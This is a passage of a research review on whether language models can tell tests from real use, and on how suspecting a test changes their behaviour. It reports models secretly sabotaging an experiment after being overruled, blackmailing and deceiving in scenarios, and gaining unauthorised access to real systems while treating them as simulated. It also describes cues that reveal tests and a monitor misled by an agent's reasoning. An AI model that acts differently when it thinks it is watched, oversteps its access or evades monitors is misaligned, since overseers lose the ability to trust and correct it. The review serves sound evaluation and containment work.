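| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0% | 100% |
| Real chats | 0% | 0% |

The usual probe had learned the layout. Rewriting real requests in a formal, academic tone without the benchmark template had almost no effect, so rigid structure mattered far more than style. The second probe did much better, and Devbunova attributes this to it having learned the context. But all the conversational test prompts came from a single collection of dialogues that also supplied training examples, so the probe may have learned to recognise the collection instead.

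Models' answers about whether a chat is a test also depend on format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports 32 runs with open-weight models using Devbunova's prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.644 on an ordinary set of test and real chats, but 0.491 once format no longer distinguished the two. The best model reached only 0.622. Current products use much larger models, which may be able to pick up subtler cues.

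In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone and 0.598 for a count of special characters. The probe was therefore using more than length and special characters, although Devbunova's results suggest that part of the remaining signal could come from the layout of benchmark questions. The same doubt may apply to the probes of Heidari and colleagues, which separate benchmark prompts from chats, and to Li and colleagues' benchmark, which has many exam-style questions.

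Adding a cue to a prompt tests the cue's effect more directly than comparing different prompts does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) added a short note to otherwise identical prompts and compared four models' behaviour in six languages. On harmful requests, a note that openly announced a safety evaluation shifted the study's measure of behaviour by 13.8. Notes that implied an evaluation through metadata or a log entry shifted it by 9.0 and 7.1 respectively, while a note saying only that responses were logged to improve the service shifted it by 2.5. One line of text can therefore change behaviour without openly announcing an evaluation, and the idea of being recorded does not explain the whole effect.

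Judges can respond to the way researchers store a transcript. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave judges each session as raw data and varied whether the conversation came before or after the system prompt and tool definitions. The order changed the realism win rates, especially for Opus 4.7, although it has nothing to do with whether a session is real. The comparison between DISH and standard Petri had the same outcome in both orders. Testers should still store real and synthetic sessions identically, because a judge may otherwise tell them apart by file format.

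### Clean data, contradictions and odd users

Kissane and colleagues looked at the reasons a judge gave when it correctly identified a coding audit. They skimmed Sonnet 4.5's reasoning, chose four common reasons, and had another model count them. When the auditor had a library of real system prompts, tools and code, the judge cited a "too clean" session much less often, and it cited unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often too. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, which Kissane and colleagues think is because the richer environments were harder for the auditor to keep track of.

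This explanation fits the simulators' difficulty with updating several records at once. But the researchers counted only audits that the judge had identified correctly. Real code let more audits escape detection, so the ones the judge still caught may have had other faults, including contradictions. Contradictions could then make up a larger share of the complaints even if the auditor contradicted itself no more often. The analysis also covers only one seed instruction.

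Agents sometimes notice invented details while they work. Lim and Neo searched 900 audits that began with part of a real coding session. In five, the target seemed unsure whether the situation was real, but no target stated outright that it was in a test. Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggested that a locked file might be a "test/sandbox mechanism" and that an identifier the auditor had made up looked like a "fake mocked value". A tester could correct the identifier, which is a fault in the simulated data, but the lock was the situation the audit was meant to create.

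The evidence on whether user messages give away a test is mixed. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) gave 15 models hints about a preferred answer, either in the user's message or in a tool result. In their reasoning, the models treated the interaction as an evaluation in 2.7% of cases when the hint was in the user's message and 0.9% when it was in the tool result. Models may be more likely to suspect a test when a hint comes from a user than when it comes from a tool.

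Ahlqvist and colleagues never saw a target say unprompted that its user might be an AI. In an early experiment, the model that chose among the auditor's drafts had instructions to consider the purpose of the conversation, the tool results and the user. The researchers removed one criterion at a time and ran 78 audits of each version. The version with all three criteria and the version without the user criterion seemed to work best, though the researchers had little confidence in the ranking. Simulated users differ measurably from people, but this evidence gives little sign that the difference makes agents suspicious, though agents may notice it without mentioning it.

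Replaying recorded sessions can itself introduce a cue. In Lim and Neo's audits, a Claude model had written the agent's earlier turns before a model from another company took over. The new model might notice that it would not have written those turns. Lim and Neo did not measure whether this happened, and a model that noticed would not necessarily suspect a test, since products also switch models mid-conversation.

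### Opportunities that are too convenient

In *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, Ivanov and Kadochnikov (2025) tried to remove the cues from a set of existing tests by rewriting them. The scenarios came from Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. In a typical one, a company's AI agent learns from an internal memo that management's goal conflicts with its own, and finds that it can edit the file that controls its monitoring.

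Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judge, gave these scenarios a probability of between 0.9 and 0.98 of being tests. The same model, now acting as editor, then received the judge's reasons and rewrote each scenario to remove them, while keeping the conflict and the information about monitoring. The probabilities stayed in the same range, even after three to five rewrites. The judge's most frequent reasons suggest why:

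| Feature | Share of judgements mentioning it |
|---|---|
| Instructions that contradict the system prompt | 97% |
| Explicit threats to the AI | 89% |
| References to monitoring and suspicious technical details | 83% |
| Embedded memos or emails that an AI would not normally see | 74% |
| A scenario with every element needed for a perfect test | 31% |

The researchers next doubled the length of the scenarios twice, softened the dilemma, and added a second change of goals, jargon, and typos. After two rounds of rewriting, these changes together lowered the probability only to between 0.80 and 0.90. More rounds brought it to about 0.75 to 0.80, but by then the scenarios no longer worked as tests. One of the researchers later reported in a comment that the judge stopped classifying the scenarios as tests when the editor was allowed to remove the conflict.

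That last observation is the best evidence that the situation itself was the cue, although the comment includes no figures. It does not show that the judge could distinguish a test from a real conflict of the same kind. The judge mostly gave the researchers' own real prompts probabilities of 0.1 to 0.35, but nothing indicates that those prompts contained such dilemmas. Claude may have treated every serious dilemma as a test. A reader who had done similar work pointed out that recent Claude models tended to give either high or low probabilities, with little in between. A fall from 0.95 to 0.83 could therefore be substantial progress towards the point where the judge switches to a low probability.

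The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used one older model as both judge and editor. Its central difficulty remains, and the shutdown scenario that Kissane and colleagues rewrote had it too. Adding a typo can make a message more natural, but it doesn't make it plausible that a company would let an agent edit the controls on its own monitoring.

### Patterns across many transcripts

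An agent can use a pattern that spans many transcripts only if it remembers other sessions or saw similar tests in training. For example, a language model that invents staff for hundreds of fictional companies may reuse the same few surnames. No single session would reveal this repetition, but a model trained on many such texts might associate those names with tests.

Timing is another plausible cue if the output includes timestamps. A simulated test suite might finish 4,000 tests in the same second it started, or every command might take a round number of seconds. There is also some evidence that length is a cue. Nguyen and colleagues found that prompt length alone predicted the setting slightly better than chance. The effect may be small for whole sessions, since equalising their lengths hardly changed Lim and Neo's win rates.

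### Real sessions mistaken for tests

Real use also contains these cues. After an informal look, Williams and colleagues report that the false alarms in ChatGPT traffic came largely from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Someone who types in a riddle to see whether ChatGPT can solve it is testing the model, so not all of these alarms were mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues found that their probe classified real mathematics questions as test-like. For a coding agent, a job applicant's practice exercise or a demonstration database full of invented customers could also resemble a test.

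A 5% false-alarm rate sounds low, but most alarms will still be wrong if tests are rare. Let π be the share of interactions that are tests, *t* the share of tests that the detector flags, and *f* the share of real interactions that it flags. The chance that an alarm is right is:

P(test | alarm) = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

If one interaction in 1,000 is a test, then in a million interactions the detector flags nearly all of the 1,000 tests. It also flags 5.38% of the 999,000 real interactions, or about 53,700, so only about 2% of the flagged interactions are tests. An agent that knew these rates should dismiss most suspicions of this strength during ordinary work.

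The share of alarms that are correct depends on the type of request. If 99 in 100 requests to edit a shutdown script come from tests, more than 99.9% of the alarms about such requests are correct for a detector with the same rates. Its real rates for these requests would probably differ, because serious or unusual requests also cause more false alarms. But a model can reasonably assign a higher probability of testing to a request about a shutdown script than to one about a rounding test, even if the two environments are equally convincing.

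Asking a model whether it is being tested also gives it evidence that it is, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. A reader of the rewriting experiment argued similarly that the question moves the model from hardly considering a test to treating one as about as likely as not. At even odds, 95% of the alarms from OpenAI's detector would be correct, instead of 2%.

### How weak evidence adds up

OpenAI's detector gives one verdict on a complete trajectory, whereas an agent collects evidence as it works. The strength of an observation *x* as evidence of a test is its log-likelihood ratio:

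ℓ(x) = ln [P(x | test) / P(x | real)]

An observation that provides 0.05 nats of evidence is only about 5% more likely in a test than in real use, so it is nearly useless alone. But evidence from independent observations adds up. A session of 100 such observations, one per turn, provides 5 nats, which multiplies the odds of a test by e⁵, or about 150.

After 100 such turns, an agent that starts with odds of 1 to 999 that it is in a test would put the odds at about 1 to 7, a probability of 13%. It would need about 138 turns to consider a test as likely as real use. An agent that starts at even odds, perhaps because the task is unusual, would be more than 99% sure after 100 turns.

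The evidence varies from turn to turn, and 0.05 nats is an average. If the total is roughly normally distributed and each turn provides *D* nats on average, the best possible detector has an AUROC after *n* turns of about:

AUROC ≈ Φ(√(nD))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *D* = 0.05, the AUROC is 0.59 after one turn and 0.99 after 100. A tester who shows judges only short excerpts could therefore approve an environment that an agent would recognise during a full session. Coding sessions are often this long, and those in *TraceLab* average 101 tool calls.

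However, the turns in a real session are not independent. If one simulator writes every tool result in the same tidy style, the tenth result adds little to what the agent learned from the first nine. If 100 turns contain only as much information as 20 independent ones, they provide 1 nat of evidence, which multiplies the odds by 2.7.

It is unclear from Ahlqvist and colleagues' results how quickly the evidence builds up. The branches they selected from longer audits were three to five times as long as standard audits, and the researchers suggest that this length may explain why judges found some of the branches unrealistic. But for Sonnet 4.6, the first branches of those audits were typically about 3.5 times as long as standard audits and still had a higher win rate, 13.7% against 8.9%. A tester could measure the effect of length directly by cutting the same synthetic sessions after 10, 50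 and 100 turns and comparing them with real sessions cut at the same points.

### Whether noise hides the cues

Testers often add typos and clutter to make synthetic data less clean. This works only if the noise is as common as in real use. Suppose 20% of real messages contain a typo and no synthetic ones do. Each clean message is then 1.25 times as likely in a test as in real use, which is 0.22 nats of evidence for a test. If the tester puts a typo in every message, the messages become much easier to recognise as synthetic, because each is now five times as likely in a test as in real use, or 1.61 nats of evidence.

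Synthetic typos can give a test away even when their average rate matches real use. In an extreme case, one user in five makes a typo in every message and the others make none, so real sessions of ten messages contain either ten typos or zero. If the tester adds typos to 20% of messages at random, about three-quarters of the synthetic sessions will contain between one and three, which no real session does. Testers can preserve such patterns by using records of whole sessions instead of adding noise one message at a time.

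Noise can make synthetic text harder for people to recognise. *OSynth* (2026), a collection of synthetic workplace meetings, had 24 people compare excerpts from real and synthetic transcripts. They identified the synthetic excerpt in 79.6% of pairs when a model had written it without obfuscation, and in 56.3% when it came from the full method, still above the 50% expected by chance. People may miss statistical patterns that a language model can detect, so the result doesn't show that the method would fool an agent.

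The model that adds the noise may leave other traces. When Devbunova had a model rewrite real requests as multiple-choice questions, the model sometimes filled in an answer. The probe classified 55% to 70% of these rewrites as tests, and 94% to 95% after Devbunova removed the answers. An experimenter who overlooked these accidental additions would have underestimated the effect of the multiple-choice format.

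Different models can also react to the same rewording in opposite ways. Nayan and colleagues neutrally paraphrased questions about whether a model was under its developer's oversight. The paraphrases made 13 of 36 models significantly less accurate and some others more accurate. A tester who removes a cue for one model therefore has to check the new version with every other model under test.

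## Whether suspecting a test changes what a model does

A model might take the example.com addresses as a sign of a test and still repair the invoice code exactly as it would in the product. The tester then loses nothing. Let *s* be the share of test sessions in which a model suspects a test, and *s′* the share of real sessions. If the model misbehaves at a rate *b₁* when it suspects a test and *b₀* when it doesn't, and these rates are the same in both settings, the test result differs from the real rate by:

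r_test − r_real = (s − s′)(b₁ − b₀)

Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time in real use, where it never suspects a test, but suspects one in 40% of test sessions. The misbehavior rate measured across the whole test will be 3.4% if suspicion lowers the rate to 1% in those sessions, and 6.6% if suspicion raises it to 9%.

The detection experiments provide evidence about *s* and *s′*. The effect of suspicion on behaviour, *b₁* − *b₀*, is harder to measure because extreme scenarios provoke both suspicion and misbehaviour. Evidence about this effect comes from what models write about their situation, from experiments that alter their internal activity, and from incidents.

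### What models write about being tested

The simplest method is to compare runs in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) did this with a simulated research project in which managers had overruled the agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in four of the other eight. Even if suspicion had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction more than half the time.

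Lynch and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from these runs. They note that Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged in secret and voiced suspicion more often than any other model they tried, and that recognising the scenario as a test could explain both.

Researchers can test more directly whether suspicion changes behaviour by editing the model's reasoning and letting it continue. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (2026), which PulseAugur summarises, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added or removed remarks about being tested. This barely changed the models' answers to safety, alignment and opinion questions. But Hobbhahn reports in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing such reasoning led to more covert behaviour. The results may differ because a model answering a question has fewer ways to misbehave than an agent with tools. Deleting a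 remark doesn't remove whatever led the model to make it, so a null result from this method is weak evidence that suspicion has no effect.

### Suppressing awareness inside the model

A more direct method changes the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Researchers write pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they involve a test. They record the activations for each prompt and subtract one average from the other:

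v = mean(h_test) − mean(h_no test)

The result, *v*, is a direction in the space of activations. While the model works on a new task, the researchers replace each activation *h* with:

h̃ = h + λv

A positive λ strengthens whatever the direction represents, and a negative λ suppresses it. This is called activation steering.

Hua and colleagues (2025) tried steering on a model they had trained to write type hints, which are optional labels in program code, in tests but not in ordinary use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) recounts that their steering made the model's behaviour in tests more like its behaviour in use, even when the prompt still contained a cue that it was in a test. They took the steering direction from the model as it was before this training, so a tester wouldn't need to know the hidden habit in advance.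 The experiment shows that steering can undo a link between suspicion and behaviour that researchers have trained into a model, but not whether ordinary models have such a link.

Anthropic tested this on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and reports the results in the model's system card (April 2026). It steered the model by adding directions to its activations. One direction came from prompts in which an agent does or doesn't recognise a test, another from prompts that do or don't mention monitoring, and a third from descriptions of agents that behave differently when someone is watching. As a control, it steered with directions from pairs unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. It set the strength at 0.1 times the size of a typical activation, roughly the most it could use before the output became strange.

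Suppressing the three directions made the model mention testing less and misbehave moderately more in automated audits. Even then, it misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Cooperation with people trying to misuse the model increased the most. The model also followed harmful system prompts and deceived users slightly more often, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. The control directions had smaller or non-significant effects.

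The size of the effect varies even among one company's models. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 with the same three kinds of prompt, deception rose more than it had in earlier models.

Anthropic also used a tool that translates activations into words to look for awareness of being tested that Mythos Preview didn't mention. Anthropic found some form of awareness in 7.6% of audit turns, mostly unspoken, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In about 2,700 turns of real internal coding sessions, it found seven cases. Alignment scores in the scenarios with the most unspoken awareness weren't obviously different from those in the rest. That comparison could easily miss a modest effect, because the scenarios also involve different tasks.

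### What else the steering might change

Steering can change a model's behaviour without acting through its awareness of being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal* points out that steering along directions for quite different properties can change how often a jailbreak succeeds, because those directions overlap with the direction for refusal. Steering might therefore make a model both suspect a test less and refuse less, without the first causing the second.

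This objection applies particularly to the Mythos Preview result, because directly weakening refusal would also mainly increase cooperation with misuse. The train sentences show that not every disturbance of the same strength has this effect, but they don't rule out an overlap with refusal, because they are unrelated to refusing.

Directions can also capture more than the trait they are named after. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers steered OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy and to scheming. Both kinds of steering raised evaluation awareness by a similar amount. Training models to be more sycophantic also seemed to make them better at noticing signs of a test. Some apparent awareness may therefore be part of a broader tendency to look for what the other party expects.

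A tester could separate the explanations by applying the same steering to requests that the model already treats as real. Suppose the steering raises compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 9% in tests and from 4% to 8% in real use. At most one point of the five-point increase in tests would then come from hiding the test, and the rest would be a side effect of the steering.

Steering may also leave much of the awareness in place. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses a model that adds a symbol to its answer when it recognises a test. A line in the system prompt changed how often the symbol appeared more than any steering direction did. A line denying that the scenario was an evaluation brought the frequency close to zero. A line describing the scenario as deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

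### When a test looks like a game

Anthropic's results fit the usual worry that a model behaves well because it suspects a test. But Google DeepMind's interpretability team found in 2026 that Gemini often behaves badly after reasoning that its situation is artificial. The team used three public sets of tests: 40 office tasks that conflict with ethical rules, a guessing game in which the agent can look up the answer, and a test that gives the agent an opportunity for blackmail. A judge model read Gemini's full reasoning and recorded what kind of situation Gemini seemed to think it was in.

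| What Gemini took the situation to be | Unethical actions, compared with its average |
|---|---|
| A trap meant to provoke a violation | Fewer |
| A test of safety or ethics | Fewer |
| A puzzle or test of ability | More |
| A simulation or role-play | More |

Across all the runs in which Gemini was clearly aware of being tested, it behaved unethically almost as often as it did in general. Comparing only aware and unaware runs would have shown almost no effect, because the average combines groups that behaved unethically more often with groups that did so less often. In the blackmail scenario, for example, Gemini sometimes treated the convenient details as a puzzle and blackmail as its solution. Some runs were harder to explain, because Gemini identified an ethics test and manipulated the data anyway.

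When the company audited Gemini models for sabotage, the models usually behaved more safely when they suspected a test. Sometimes, though, a model concluded that the test was of its ability to deceive, and tried to pass by deceiving.

Google DeepMind says it has no direct evidence that these interpretations caused the behaviour. It thinks deliberate excuses are unlikely, because graders in such tests usually score a model's actions rather than its reasons. But a model trained to finish tasks might favour whichever reading of its situation lets it continue, even if it isn't trying to persuade a grader.

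The findings for Claude and Gemini are compatible if behaviour depends on how a model interprets the purpose of the artificial setting. A model has a reason to be careful if it interprets the setting as an ethics test, but to play along if it interprets it as a game. Models may tend towards different interpretations, and the same model can make either one depending on the scenario. This may partly explain why misbehaviour rose in three models and fell in GPT-5.5 when Ahlqvist and colleagues made their audits more realistic, although the audits' content also changed.

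Google DeepMind notes that a test a model recognises may give neither an upper nor a lower limit on its misbehaviour in real use. How useful steering is also depends on how the model behaved without it. If a model behaves perfectly, then misbehaves when researchers steer it to suppress its awareness of being tested, the misbehaviour is worth reporting even if steering had side effects. If a model misbehaves, apparently because it treats the test as a game, and steering makes it behave well, that is only weak evidence that it would behave well in real use.

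### Newer models mention tests more often

If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, more frequent suspicion distorts the results more. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) reports that the model mentioned testing significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic has found only modest effects on behaviour so far. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentaries on system cards, notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic also found that this model said it suspected a test more often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview did, although results from Petri suggested the opposite. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as mentioned earlier, referred to testing more often than its predecessor.

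These counts may become less reliable as models gain more control over what they write. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning.

Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

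### Real systems taken for simulated ones

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examines four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a fictional scenario and told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The cases involved four models and seven runs. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

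Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. To test how well the evidence supported this, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified such signs in only 1% of its actions and described the results as part of the simulation in 72%.

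The model's statements about whether its surroundings were real also had little connection with what it did. At one decision point, Anthropic added stronger evidence that the surroundings were real and let the model continue. The model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from acting against that target, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

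The behaviour of another model in the incidents, one Anthropic uses only for internal research, depended much more on whether it believed the situation was real. It had stopped its attack after recognising a real company. When Anthropic reran the session from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of continuations. It stopped in all of them when the researchers added to its reasoning that the situation was real, and in none when they added that it was simulated. These additions may also have worked as instructions, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of belief.

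Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic tried adding different kinds of information:

| Information added | Any action against the real system | Actions beyond reading data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing an established business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
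| An instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Making the target look more real had almost no effect on the agents' behavior, but they behaved very differently when it was clear that they lacked permission. Whether an agent is careful therefore depends on more than how realistic its environment is.

The incidents also show that a model's stated reasons are limited evidence of why it acted. When Anthropic first described three of the cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it attributed the attacks to a belief that the targets were simulated. By September, it thought the models' own statements didn't justify such a strong claim. Its readings of Mythos 5's internal activity suggested unspoken doubts, but it considers those readings inconclusive.

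Anthropic then recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulated audit. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. The audit can't show whether they would have stopped in a real system. The rates are also probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because the auditor was trying to provoke harmful actions.

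### What to tell the agent, and how to contain it

Testers often tell an agent that its surroundings are simulated so that it will be willing to do the exercise. If the statement is false, it gives the agent a reason to dismiss every sign that the system is real. If it is true, the test measures behaviour under an assumption that the agent won't have in the product. For example, if a coding assistant deletes a database after reading that the database is a dummy, the tester learns little about how the assistant would treat a customer's data.

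A safer prompt specifies which systems the agent may use and makes clear that the rule applies whether or not they are real. None of the prompts in the four incidents did this. However, wording alone may not be enough. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of the limits of its task just before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The software's permissions therefore also need to enforce the limits, as they do in a real product.

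The agent also needs a way to report that a task is impossible. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the session. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a penalty-free way to stop, the model always used it within four turns of losing its target.

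Impossible tasks can cause similar problems in training. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that it was in a simulation. These were mostly computer-use tasks, and in some, a fault had made the intended solution unavailable. Environments that reward an agent for continuing anyway could teach it to make the same excuse in real use.

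Isolation has to hold even if the agent ignores everything it reads. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Testers can check the isolation from inside the environment before each run instead of relying on the specification. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar failure at the institute. A misconfiguration had made a security test impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but caused no damage.

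Some tests need real connections. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions there. Such tests need a monitor that can stop the agent and doesn't rely on the agent's account of its situation. One monitor that Anthropic tried on the Mythos 5 transcript flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the same monitor flagged about 50%.
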